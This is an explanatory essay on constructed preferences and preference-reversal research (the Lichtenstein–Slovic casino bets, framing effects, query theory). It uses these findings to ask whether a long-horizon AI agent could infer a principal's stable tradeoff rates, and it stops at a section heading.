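# Constructed preferences and whether a person has one set of values for an AI agent to infer

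## What would it mean for a person to have one set of values an agent could infer?

Constructed preferences are preferences that people form while making a decision or answering a question, instead of retrieving them from memory. The idea comes from behavioral decision research, the branch of psychology that studies how people judge and choose. It developed from the 1970s on, as experimenters found that people's answers changed depending on how a question was asked. Economists have traditionally assumed instead that a person already has a ranking of everything she might choose and that her choices reveal it. The difference matters to anyone who acts on someone else's behalf, and matters more the longer they act without checking back.

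Suppose a person hands much of her practical life to an AI agent for several years, letting it sift her job offers, watch her spending, book her travel and schedule her health appointments. She is the *principal*, and the AI is a *long-horizon agent* because it makes many linked decisions for her with little supervision. Very few of these decisions involve only money or only time. The better-paid job has the longer commute, the cheap flight leaves at five in the morning, and the specialist who is free next week charges twice as much as the one who is booked until spring. If she had to answer a question about every decision, there would be little point in having the agent. So the agent needs some idea of how much money she would give up for an hour, or how many hours for her health. A *tradeoff rate* is how much of one thing a person would give up for one more unit of another. The simplest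 hope is that she has a single set of these rates, which the agent can learn from one part of her life and apply to the rest.

### The additive model

Decision analysts have a standard way to write such a set of rates down:

V(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here x is an option, say a job offer, and x₁ to xₙ are its levels on n *attributes*, the differences between options that the principal cares about. For example, x₁ might be the salary, x₂ the free hours the job leaves her each week, and x₃ a measure of its effect on her health. Each vᵢ is a function that turns a level into a score, usually scaled so that the worst level under consideration scores 0 and the best scores 1 (Smith and Dyer, 2021, *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*). Each wᵢ is a *weight*, a number between 0 and 1 that scales the attribute's contribution, and the weights add up to 1. V(x) is the total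 of the weighted scores, and she prefers the option with the higher total.

With three or more attributes, an additive function like this sum exists if and only if the attributes are "mutually preferentially independent", a result for which Smith and Dyer cite, among others, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook. Mutual preferential independence means that her tradeoffs within any group of attributes don't depend on the levels of the others. For example, the pay she would give up for a free hour has to be the same when she is well as when she is recovering from surgery, which is easy to doubt.

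With two attributes the theorem needs a stricter condition, and Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, shows how a house buyer might violate it. The buyer values extra rooms if the house is cheap enough to leave him money for parties, but if it is expensive, they are only more to clean. The value of space depends on the price, so he can't give it a fixed number of points. Sometimes choosing different attributes solves the problem. Morton's buyer cares less about a nearby swimming pool if there is also a park, and a single attribute, facilities for exercise, can replace the two.

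Even a principal who meets the condition perfectly can lead an agent astray by honestly answering a natural question. Smith and Dyer imagine someone who values a stretch of life by multiplying its quality (from 0, a state comparable with death, to 1, perfect health) by the square root of its length in years and by a function of yearly consumption. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with the same ranking, so the additive model fits her. An analyst asks her which quality of life lies halfway between 0.2 and 1.0, and she says 0.6, but the midpoint in the additive model is about 0.45. She would give up the same number of years to climb from 0.2 to that midpoint as from the midpoint to 1.0 (40 years, if she starts from 50 in each case). An agent that put her 0.6 into the formula could rank her options wrongly.

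### Weights and ranges

Suppose the salaries on offer run from $80,000 to $100,000 and the free hours from 20 to 30 a week. Suppose both scoring functions are straight lines, so each extra dollar counts as much as the last, and so does each extra hour. The principal says that pay and free time matter equally to her, and the agent records weights of 0.5 and 0.5. One more free hour a week is a tenth of the range, so it adds 0.5 × 1/10 = 0.05 to V. One more dollar of salary adds 0.5 × 1/20,000 = 0.000025. Since 0.05 / 0.000025 = 2,000, an extra free hour each week is worth $2,000 a year to her, or about $38 per hour over 52 weeks.

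Then the agent widens its search, and salaries now run from $80,000 to $180,000. She still says "equal". A dollar now adds only 0.000005, so the weekly hour has become worth $10,000 a year, about $192 for each actual hour. In general the rate is

(weight on hours ÷ weight on salary) × (salary range ÷ hours range)

and if the weights stay put while a range stretches, the rate stretches with it. This can change which job she ends up in. Take one offer at $98,000 with 22 free hours and another at $82,000 with 28. Over the narrow range the first wins, 0.55 to 0.45. Over the wide range the second wins, 0.41 to 0.19, and neither offer has changed. To hold the hour at $2,000 she would have had to raise the weight on salary to five times the weight on time, roughly 0.83 against 0.17.

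Decision analysts call this requirement, that weights be proportional to ranges, the range sensitivity principle. *Benefits of Global Scaling in Multicriteria Decision Analysis*, a 2009 article in *Judgment and Decision Making*, criticises the common textbook practice of scaling each attribute to the options at hand, because this scaling amplifies small differences. If the last two remaining offers differ by $500 in pay, that $500 fills the whole scale from 0 to 1.

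"How important is money to you, compared with time?" is a bad question for an agent to ask. Morton even calls such questions meaningless, although people answer them readily. He says the value of a definite change, which he calls a swing, does have meaning. In his example, a fairy godmother offers to improve a house that is the worst on every count. The buyer says which improvement he wants first, which second, and how much the second is worth as a fraction of the first. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, likewise defines a value tradeoff as how much a person must gain on one objective to make up for achieving a certain amount less on another. He identifies 12 important mistakes that people often make in setting those amounts.

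A person with a single, stable value function can still show different tradeoff rates at different starting points. Morton's buyer minds the step from £180,000 to £220,000 as much as the longer step from £120,000 to £180,000. An extra 200 square feet is therefore worth £60,000 to him if he starts from £120,000, but £40,000 if he starts from £180,000. Before an agent concludes from two different rates that someone is inconsistent, it has to check that both rates had the same starting point.

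### What consistency requires

For V to exist, in the additive form or any other, her preferences need two properties, which Slovic defines in *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review for *American Psychologist*. Preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, she prefers one, prefers the other, or is indifferent between them. They are *transitive* if, whenever she prefers x to y and y to z, she also prefers x to z. For a finite list of options, these properties guarantee that some function gives higher numbers to preferred options. Morton illustrates the need for transitivity with someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to hot chocolate and hot chocolate to tea. Tea would need a higher number than coffee, coffee a higher number than hot chocolate, and hot chocolate a higher number than tea, which is impossible.

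Completeness and transitivity concern the ranking itself. Two further principles, which Slovic treats as a basic assumption of rational theories of choice, apply when someone tries to find out what the ranking is. *Procedure invariance* requires that equivalent ways of eliciting a preference give the same ordering. Slovic compares this to weighing two objects. A pan balance shows directly which is heavier, while a sliding scale gives a reading for each separately, and in proper physical measurement the two methods always agree on the order. Choosing between two job offers is like using the pan balance, and naming the salary at which one offer would just match the other is like using the sliding scale. *Description invariance* requires that equivalent descriptions of the same options give the same ordering. For example, a four-day week at 80 percent of full pay should rank the same whether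 the employer presents it as Fridays off or as a 20 percent pay cut.

### Four tests

A person has a *global value structure* if the same tradeoff rates hold across procedures, descriptions, life domains and times. A person can pass some of these four tests and fail others. Passing each one justifies something that a long-horizon agent will have reason to do.

Her rate should be the same across procedures, so the rate the agent works out from her choices among job offers should match the rate implied by the salary she names when it asks her to make two offers equal. If the two match, the agent can learn from whichever kind of evidence is easiest to collect. The best-known failures are *preference reversals*, in which one method ranks A above B and an equivalent method ranks B above A. Her rate should also be the same across descriptions, so rewording an offer should not change it. This matters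 more for an agent than for most advisers, because the agent will often write the summary she reads.

The test across domains is the most demanding of the four for this agent. If an hour a week is worth $2,000 a year to her when she picks a job, she should pay up to about $115 extra for a flight that saves three hours, and pay at a similar rate for a clinic nearer home. When she won't, the reason is often that an hour at home with her family is a different good from an hour in an airport, and the agent should then treat the two as separate attributes. But any inconsistency can be explained this way. Splitting the attributes finely enough makes any record of choices look coherent, and leaves the agent with nothing it can apply from one domain to another. A person who fails this test may still have *local preferences*, which rank the options in one particular decision and imply nothing about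 the others.

Consistency across times requires that the rates the agent learned in its first year still hold in its fourth. If they don't, the principal is not necessarily at fault. She may have had a child or been ill, and now have definite but new rates. The practical result is much the same for an agent still using the old ones.

Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, point out that the functions economists and psychologists use to represent preferences imply infinite precision, so that one can calculate an exact equivalence between any amounts of two attributes. No one's answers are that precise. If a person values an hour at $1,900 on Monday and $2,200 on Thursday, the difference is no reason to conclude that she has no global structure, and an agent can average the two figures. But if her choices keep putting the hour near $2,000 and her stated prices keep putting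 it near $6,000, neither method supports the average of $4,000, and more data of the same kind will only make the agent more confident in it.

### Three umpires, and Fischhoff's range

Slovic opens his review with a passage from 1990 in which Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler use an old joke about three baseball umpires to illustrate three views of what values are. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, which represents the view that values exist, like body temperature, and people report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. The second calls them as they are, meaning that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them", which corresponds to the view that people commonly construct their values during elicitation. Tversky and Thaler judged that the research they reviewed fitted the third view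 best.

The three views imply different test results. If the second umpire is right, the principal passes all four tests and the agent only has to ask. If the first is right, she may fail some, but only because of measurement error. She still has true values, and better questions or corrections for known biases should make her answers agree. If the third is right, there may be no set of values for her answers to converge on, and an agent that keeps improving its measurements is wasting its effort.

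In a 1991 article, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff made the choice less stark by describing a range of positions. At one end is *articulated values*, the view that people hold a considered answer to any question about what they want, so the questioner only has to ask clearly and record the answer. At the other end is *basic values*, the view that people have settled answers only to the most familiar questions and must work out the rest on the spot from a few general commitments. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012) takes a position of this second kind, because nobody can know what they want in all possible situations. Between the two is *partial perspectives*, the view that people have stable views of moderate complexity, which help with a hard question but don't settle it. The principal might be quite sure that she will not take another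 job with weekend work, but have no idea what a shorter commute is worth to her.

Fischhoff's range improves on the joke because it lets one person fall at different points for different decisions. Slovic similarly limits his constructive view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, careers, homes and surgical treatments. Unfortunately, these overlap with the decisions for which the principal would most want her agent to know what she values. She is much more likely to have articulated values about her weekly groceries, where a mistake matters less.

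### No stable weights is not the same as no values

A person whose weights are unstable can still care strongly about particular things. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, a 1993 critique of surveys that ask people to price things like clean air and wetlands, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people have strong feelings and values about such things but have never put them into numbers, let alone money. The principal may care a great deal about seeing her father every month, and just as much about her career, without having a rate at which she would trade visits for promotions. Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who suspected that for many decisions "there exists nothing to be maximized", because people have many goals with no common measure, and that the ordering of options may be only partial.

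Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, extend the claim to everyday choice. In their view there is no universal scale of value, and people can compare options only by a specific "covering value", which may reflect their current goals, motivations or state. The principal can then tell the agent which of two jobs is better for her career and which is better for her family, but still have no scale for combining the two answers. They acknowledge that this is a minority position, since models of decision-making in economics and psychology typically assume a common scale of value.

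Having no exchange rate also differs from having an extreme one. Some people say that they would not give up a certain forest, or a human life, for any amount of money. The psychologists Baron and Leshner (2000) treat such "protected values" as implying an infinite rate of substitution. An agent can follow a single infinite rate by protecting that value first and considering money only when choosing between options that protect it equally well. If two infinite rates conflict, the agent has no clear instruction. It also has none when a person has no rate, because she has *incomplete preferences*, meaning that she does not rank some pairs of options but is not indifferent between them either.

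Incomplete preferences and indifference look alike from the outside, because in both cases the person says she can't choose. Philosophers distinguish them by slightly improving one of the options. Suppose she can't decide between the job near her father and the job with better prospects, and the second employer then offers another $500 a year. If she had been indifferent, she would now choose the second job. If she still can't choose, she wasn't indifferent, and her preferences between the two jobs are incomplete. She does prefer the improved offer to the original one, so her preferences are definite when only money differs. But she has no rate for trading better prospects against being near her father. How an agent should act when her preferences are incomplete is a separate problem from detecting that they are.

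## Do people's tradeoffs survive a change in how they are asked?

Psychologists first tested procedure invariance with gambles. Gambles are convenient because a few numbers describe them completely and an experimenter can play them out for real money. They also let an experimenter offer a better chance of winning in exchange for a smaller prize. If someone has a single rate for trading chance against prize, she should rank two gambles the same way whether she chooses between them or puts a price on each.

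### Bets in a Las Vegas casino

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, describe a game that they set up on the balcony of the Four Queens Casino, with a computer screen, a roulette wheel and a professional dealer. One pair of bets looked like this:

- The safer bet gave an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24.
- The long shot gave a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5.

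Both are worth 9 chips on average. Each player first chose between the bets in 10 favorable pairs like this one and 10 unfavorable pairs that mirrored them. Later the player saw all 40 bets again, one at a time, and named a selling price for each. The dealer then spun the wheel to produce a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as the player's price, he sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise he had to play it. This rule rewards honesty, because a player who names too high a price will sometimes have to play a bet when he would rather have taken the offer.

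Players chose the safer bet in 229 (47 percent) of the 484 favorable cases that Lichtenstein and Slovic analyzed. In 185 of those cases (81 percent), the same player later put a higher price on the long shot. For the pair shown above, the figure was 87 percent, according to Slovic. The opposite inconsistency was much rarer, as players chose the long shot 255 times but put a higher price on the safer bet in only 25 of those cases.

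The unfavorable bets make it unlikely that players set high prices just because they enjoyed gambling and wanted to keep playing. For these bets, players named what they would pay to get out of a bet, and enjoyment of gambling would have kept those payments low. Yet in 85 of the 112 cases in which players chose the bet with the large possible loss, they then offered more to get out of it than to get out of the alternative. This part of the evidence is weaker, since Lichtenstein and Slovic had to drop 182 of 530 pairs of responses, mostly because the player had treated one bet as good and the other as bad. The stakes were also modest. Most of the 53 completed games used five-cent chips, although one player lost $82.75.

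A preference reversal can cost a person money. Suppose a player prefers the safer of two bets but values it at 10 chips and the long shot at 20, and will buy or sell at those prices. The dealer sells him the long shot for 20, lets him swap it for the safer bet, and buys that back for 10. The player has lost 10 chips and holds neither bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic had already found this pattern in people's bids in three laboratory experiments, reported in 1971 in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*. Slovic says they could turn people who persisted in it into "money pumps" of this kind. An agent that bought things at its principal's stated prices and exchanged them according to her choices could accidentally lose her money in the same way.

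Economists took notice of preference reversals when David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate them in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They worked from a list of thirteen criticisms and possible artifacts, including the possibility that participants had behaved oddly because the earlier experimenters were psychologists. They paid participants for their decisions, controlled for the order of the tasks, let people say they were indifferent, and tested whether people were bargaining when they named a price. The reversals persisted. Other economists offered more money and put the cash on the desk in front of the participant, which lowered the rate somewhat but left a substantial number of reversals.

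### Intransitive preferences or conflicting methods

A preference reversal can arise in two ways. A person might have intransitive preferences, which her choices and her prices both reflect accurately. Or her preferences might be transitive within each method, while the two methods produce different rankings. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, distinguished between these explanations by adding a sum of cash.

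Suppose a woman chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the long shot at $20 and the safer bet at $10. The experimenter picks an amount between her two prices, say $15, and asks her to choose between $15 and each bet.

| $15 or the long shot? | $15 or the safer bet? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $15 | Her choices are intransitive: safer bet over long shot, long shot over $15, $15 over safer bet |
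| $15 | $15 | She overpriced the long shot |
| Long shot | Safer bet | She underpriced the safer bet |
| $15 | Safer bet | She did both |

Reversals occurred at the usual rate, between 40 and 50 percent. Only 10 percent of them were intransitive, and the other 90 percent violated procedure invariance. Overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals. "Overpricing" means only that a person's price was too high to agree with their choices, not that the choices were right.

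Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, doubt this diagnosis for two reasons. Participants' payments depended only on which bet they priced higher, so they had no reason to name the exact amount each bet was worth to them. And a preset sum like $15 will reveal a person's intransitive preferences only if it falls in the narrow range where those preferences form a cycle.

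They also show how ordinary wavering can look like intransitivity. Suppose 100 people are exactly torn between the two bets and, on average, value both at the same sum of money. They are less sure about the value of the long shot, so when offered somewhat more than that sum, they still choose the long shot over the cash 27 percent of the time, but the safer bet only 7 percent of the time. The chance that one of them picks the safer bet over the long shot, the long shot over the cash and the cash over the safer bet is 0.5 × 0.27 × 0.93, or about 0.13. The chance of the opposite cycle is 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73, or about 0.03. An experimenter would see 12 or 13 people make the first cycle and two or three make the second, and might well take this for a systematic violation of transitivity, although everyone's underlying preferences are transitive.

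To limit the effect of noise, Loomes and Pogrebna inferred values from repeated choices. They offered 101 people two bets, a 30 percent chance of £40 and a 70 percent chance of £15. Each person chose between each bet and nine sure amounts from £4 to £12, four times each. The value of a bet was the sure amount at which a person took the bet about half the time. The values inferred this way contradicted the person's usual choice between the two bets for only 10 of the 101. But when Loomes and Pogrebna elicited values directly, by the standard pricing method, the familiar reversals were common again among the same people.

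So people were consistent within their choices and within their prices, but the two didn't match. An agent that learned only from its principal's choices could therefore predict her next choice well without learning a tradeoff rate that it can use elsewhere.

### Why money counts for more in a price

Tversky and colleagues attribute the overpricing to *scale compatibility*, the tendency to give an attribute more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so the prize weighs more when people set a price than when they choose. Slovic gives two reasons to expect this. Translating a probability into dollars takes extra mental work, which adds error and may weaken the probability's influence. A request for dollars also draws attention to the dollar amounts already on the page.

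If that is right, reversals should be rarer when the prizes aren't money. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested this with prizes such as a week's pass to every movie theater in town or a dinner for two at a good restaurant. The rate of reversals fell from 41 percent with cash prizes to 24 percent with the non-cash ones. More than half of the effect remained, and compatibility between dollar prices and dollar prizes can't explain that part.

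Compatibility also predicts reversals when the outcomes are certain. Tversky and colleagues offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, and 74 percent chose the earlier payment. When asked for the smallest immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each payment, 75 percent named a larger sum for the later one. More than half of the participants reversed their preference between the two questions. Someone planning her savings with an agent could therefore look impatient if the agent asked her to choose between two plans, and patient if it asked what each was worth to her today.

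### Lives against money

Pricing is one kind of *matching*, in which a person adjusts one attribute of an option until the option is as good as another. In a 1975 study, Slovic compared matching with choice, using options such as baseball players described by batting average and home runs. Participants first adjusted pairs of players until they considered the two equally valuable. When they chose between the same players in a later session, they tended to pick the one who was better on the more important attribute. In 1988, Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic turned this finding into the *prominence hypothesis* that the more important attribute weighs more in choice than in matching.

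Their best-known test concerned two highway safety programs. One would hold yearly casualties to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the other would hold them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. The first program costs $43 million more and prevents 70 more casualties, about $614,000 for each. Of the people who chose between the programs, 67 percent took the safer one. Other groups saw the same problem with one of the four numbers missing and filled in a value that would make the programs equally attractive. If someone wrote $40 million as the cost of the safer program, for example, the experimenters inferred that she would choose the cheaper program when the safer one cost $55 million. By this inference, only 4 percent favored the safer program.

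Most choosers acted as if preventing a casualty was worth more than $614,000, and nearly all matchers as if it was worth less. It isn't obvious which group to believe. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic suggest that people asked to choose tend to take whichever option is better on the most important attribute, because that is easier than working out a tradeoff and easier to defend afterward. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, concludes that choice is too sensitive to the general importance of an attribute. But if the compatibility hypothesis is right, the matching answers are distorted too, because people who fill in a dollar figure are likely to give the dollars too much weight.

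Julie Irwin and colleagues used both ideas to predict a reversal between goods of different kinds. Their participants chose between better air quality and an upgraded computer, and also named a cash equivalent for each. The researchers expected people to choose the air because it is a nobler reason for a choice, but to put a higher cash value on the computer because computers have familiar prices. 41 percent of respondents did so. Gregory and colleagues report that, in the same line of research, about 35 percent of respondents either refused to say what they would pay for an air-quality improvement or said zero, while giving it strong value on other scales. Someone who looked only at the payment answers would have concluded that these people didn't care about the air.

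The same thing could easily happen with a principal's family or her health. If the agent infers her tradeoffs from the jobs she picks, it may overstate how much pay she would give up in general to live near her father, and if it asks what raise would make up for moving away, it may understate that amount.

### Consistent comparisons with no fixed price

In a 1979 study, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people how serious a loss to society a death was from each of 34 causes, ranging from smoking to nuclear accidents. Participants said how many times greater or smaller each loss was than a standard loss, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. If people had dollar figures in mind, the $10,000 group's multipliers should have been 100 times larger.

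The two groups gave almost identical multipliers. Gregory and colleagues report that the average for a death caused by alcohol was 0.91 in the first group and 0.89 in the second, which implies values of $910,000 and $8,900. Across the 34 causes, the two groups' averages had a correlation of 0.94. Participants clearly agreed about which deaths were more serious, and roughly by how much, but they had no dollar amount attached to any of them. Gregory and colleagues allow that there may be other explanations, and one is that people ignored the standard and used the multipliers as a plain rating scale. Even so, an analyst who took the answers at face value would be wrong by a factor of up to 100.

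In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported a similar pattern for things that are easier to price than deaths, such as wine, chocolates and computer accessories. They had 55 business students write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, say whether they would buy each product at that price, and then state the most they would pay. Students with the highest fifth of numbers offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those with the lowest fifth offered about $16. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines. The researchers called this *coherent arbitrariness*, meaning that an irrelevant number moves all of a person's prices up or down but leaves them in a sensible order.

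Later experiments have not supported an effect of that size. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure in 2012 and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. In a large 2020 sample, Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof found no effect on the price of a bottle of wine when participants could see that the starting number was random. A 2021 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides still found a moderate effect on average. The safest assumption is probably that a starting number will shift a principal's prices somewhat, and more so if she has reason to think it informative. An agent's numbers will usually look informative. If it asks "Would you pay $60 for a faster connection?", she may reasonably take $60 as a hint about the going rate.

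### Wording and what stands next to an option

Tests of description invariance change the wording of a choice but keep the method of asking the same. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, show that preferences often reverse under such changes. In their best-known problem, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 of them for certain, and another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the people who read this version, 72 percent chose the certain program. A second group read about the same programs in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying under the certain program, and only 22 percent chose it.

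The effect is real but smaller than this experiment suggested. The first Many Labs project repeated a set of classic experiments with more than 6,000 participants in 36 samples and estimated the effect at 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in the original. That is a gap of roughly 27 percentage points between the two framings instead of 50. Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 papers, which covered many kinds of framing task, had found an effect of only 0.31. Steiger and Kühberger reanalyzed those data in 2018 with a method that corrects for selective publication and got 0.52, close to the Many Labs figure.

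Researchers also disagree about whether the two descriptions are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be, which makes the certain program sound better than "400 people will die" does. David Mandel found in 2014 that the framing effect disappeared when the descriptions said *exactly* 200 and *exactly* 400, but Chick, Reyna and Corbin still found framing effects in 2016 after removing the ambiguity. This dispute matters for agents that write summaries, because a principal who responds to a hint in the wording may be sensibly inferring what her agent thinks.

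Preferences can also reverse when the wording stays the same but people see the options together instead of separately. In a 1996 experiment, Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a secondhand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 if it was the intact one and $20 if it was the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. Hsee argued that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, so the number counts for little until they have another dictionary to compare it with, while anyone can see that a torn cover is bad.

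A related finding by Hsee has replicated unusually well. In his 1998 study, people judged a friend who gave them a $45 scarf, expensive for a scarf, as more generous than a friend who gave them a $55 coat, cheap for a coat. Many Labs 2, with thousands of participants, found an effect of 0.78 standard deviations, slightly above the original 0.69. Each participant saw only one gift, so this result confirms the effect when gifts are judged alone but doesn't test whether it reverses when people see both.

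If an agent sends a person apartments one at a time, she will say a lot about ugly kitchens and little about floor area. If it sends her a table of ten, floor area will start to matter to her. The table shows her how large each difference is, but some differences that look large there may hardly affect her once she lives in one apartment and is no longer comparing it with the others. The table therefore isn't necessarily the better basis for her decision.

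### The decision analyst's own questions

Decision analysts try to avoid these problems by breaking a decision into attributes and asking people to weight them. The weights people give also depend on how the analysts ask. In 1988, Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt found that people gave an objective more total weight when they weighted its parts separately than when they weighted it as a whole.

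For example, suppose a principal divides 100 points evenly among pay, free time and health, so that health gets 33. The agent then replaces health with sleep, fitness and stress. If she again divides her points evenly, each of the five attributes gets 20, and health gets 60 in total. Real people don't divide points so mechanically, so the shift would usually be smaller, but the agent's choice of attributes still affects the weights it measures. Listing hours at home separately from hours in airports may also make time as a whole look more important.

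Weights should also change with the range of an attribute, but von Nitzsch and Weber reported in 1993 that people adjust them too little. In the earlier example, the wider range of salaries called for a weight on salary five times the weight on time. Suppose the principal adjusts it only to twice the weight on time. The agent would then value a weekly free hour at (1/2) × ($100,000 ÷ 10), or $5,000 a year, which is two and a half times the correct figure of $2,000.

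Baron connects this with a wider insensitivity to quantity, in which people respond to how important a kind of good is but give little weight to how much of it they would get. In one study he reviews, people would pay only 20 percent more for a car safety device that prevented 12 injuries per 100,000 than for one that prevented 4. If the smaller reduction is worth $100 and the larger one $120, each injury prevented per 100,000 is worth $25 in the first case and $10 in the second, and we have no good way to say what a reduction of 8 is worth.

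Simpler questions don't reliably help. In Daniel McFadden's large survey on preserving wilderness, people who named their own figure would pay 57 percent more for 57 areas than for one. People who only answered yes or no to a set price would pay about 34 percent more for the 57 areas, and they valued one area above three. An agent that asks "Would you pay $200 a year for better sleep?" may therefore get a clear yes that depends little on how much the person's sleep would improve.

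### From group averages to one principal

Many of these experiments put each question to a different group, so nobody gave two conflicting answers. Percentages can still show the minimum share of people who would contradict themselves if asked both ways. In the highway problem, 67 percent chose the life-saving program, while 4 percent gave matching answers that favored it. If the groups were alike, at least 63 percent of people would give conflicting answers. We can't calculate this from average prices. A $40 gap between average offers for a keyboard could mean that everyone's offer changed, or that some people's changed a lot while the others already knew what a keyboard was worth to them.

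Experiments that ask the same person twice are more informative, and they find differences between people. In the casino, 33 players could have shown reversals in both directions; 28 of them showed the predicted kind more often, and five did not. In the air-quality experiment, 59 percent of respondents did not make the predicted reversal, but not all of them have stable rates. Someone who greatly prefers the computer will choose it and price it higher even if her rates shift a good deal between the two questions. Similarly, six of the casino players chose the long shot in every favorable pair, so they could not make the predicted reversal.

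The options were also often unfamiliar. Few people have ever put a selling price on a gamble, let alone on a death from pesticides. Gregory and colleagues expect money values to become less reliable as people have less experience buying the good, from groceries through appliances, cars and homes to clean air and endangered species. Collins and James (2015) note that some market experiments with gambles reduced reversals, and Slovic adds that repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency finally removed them.

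Baron thinks it is too early to give up on measurement. He argues that people who have to construct an answer may still have values, and lack only the information to apply them. Someone who cares about wild animals but doesn't know what an oil spill does to sea otters has to guess when asked in a survey what preventing the spill is worth. He considers the missing information manageable when the questions are about a person's own health. This is a fair reply to the studies of air and wilderness, but it does less to explain the bets, where participants had all the relevant numbers.

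An agent could find out whether its principal is one of the consistent people only by asking her about the same options in more than one way, and several times, to separate a real conflict from wavering. That takes many questions. In their first experiment, Loomes and Pogrebna asked each participant 180 questions, all built around a single pair of bets.

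## How is a preference built at the moment of choice?

An agent that understood how its principal arrives at her answers might need to ask fewer questions. It could correct for the effect of how a question is asked, just as someone who knows that a bathroom scale reads two pounds heavy can still use it. Psychologists and economists have proposed several accounts of how people answer questions about their preferences. The accounts differ on what a person has in memory before the question is asked, and therefore on what an observer could learn from her answers.

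### Putting questions to memory

Weber and Johnson treat a preference as something people assemble from memory. Someone deciding what an apartment is worth to her asks herself about its good and bad points, usually without noticing. The order matters because recalling one set of facts temporarily makes competing facts harder to recall. For example, hearing your old phone number can stop you from recalling the new one just as you were about to remember it. The task usually determines the order. People who have to pick one of three CDs look first for merits, while people who have to reject one look first for faults. A homeowner setting a price thinks first about the house's merits, and a buyer may start with its faults.

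This account, called query theory, offers an explanation of the *endowment effect*, in which people demand more for something they own than other people would give up to get it. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan tested it in *Aspects of Endowment* (2007). They gave some participants a mug to keep or sell, and offered others a choice between the mug and various sums of cash. Participants listed their thoughts as they decided. On a scale from −1 (every reason against having the mug came first) to 1 (every reason for having it came first), the owners averaged 0.62 and the others 0.26. The researchers then reversed the usual order, so that owners began with reasons against having the mug and the others began with reasons for it. The gap between the two groups' prices disappeared, although everyone had considered both sides. In another experiment, changing the order produced a similar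 gap among people who did not own the mug.

If query theory is right, the person has facts and associations about the mug in memory, but no price. An observer who asked her for reasons in both orders could make a good list of what matters to her. He couldn't say which order gives the true price, because the theory doesn't treat either order as more correct. He couldn't simply correct for the order either. Weber and Johnson describe studies by Stephen Hoch in which people gave reasons for and against buying a product and then predicted whether they would buy it. The first set of reasons usually had more influence, but when Hoch put a delay before the prediction, the second set had more.

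The theory may also explain why people often neglect what else they could do with their money. In pilot tests, Weber and Johnson found that people could name the price of a flight from Los Angeles to Chicago within two or three seconds, but struggled to name something that costs $400. They suggest that memory holds much more organized information about goods than about the uses of a given sum. A principal whose agent asks whether a trip is worth $400 would therefore have many thoughts about the trip and few about other uses for the money.

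Asking people about a preference can also change it. Weber and Johnson cite marketing studies in which asking people once whether they intended to buy a computer raised purchases by about a third over the following months. Some of their other evidence looks weaker now. They cite a well-known study in which people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age, but Stéphane Doyen and colleagues failed to reproduce it in 2012. The experiments on the order of reasons don't depend on that kind of effect.

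A simpler explanation of the endowment effect leaves the person with a definite value. Weaver and Frederick argued in *A Reference Price Theory of the Endowment Effect* (2012) that people are reluctant to trade on bad terms. Suppose a mug is worth $4 to someone and costs $7 in the shops. She won't pay more than $4 for it, but she won't sell it for less than $7 because she would feel cheated. Her buying and selling prices differ even though she has one value for the mug, and an observer who knows the shop price can work out that value. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, endorses the argument. The theory doesn't obviously explain why reversing the order of reasons closed the gap between buying and selling prices, unless owners took the request to begin with the mug's faults as a hint that it wasn't worth much.

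Dean, Ortoleva and colleagues found that the price people ask to sell a thing is at best slightly correlated with the price they offer to buy it. Across all their participants the correlation was slightly negative, and in earlier experiments with students it was between 0.15 and 0.2. This is hard to reconcile with any account in which selling prices are buying prices plus a fairly constant markup, because people who ask a lot would then also tend to offer a lot. Yet each price was fairly stable over time, so an agent could learn what its principal tends to ask and what she tends to offer, but knowing one would not help it much in predicting the other.

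### Values as ranks

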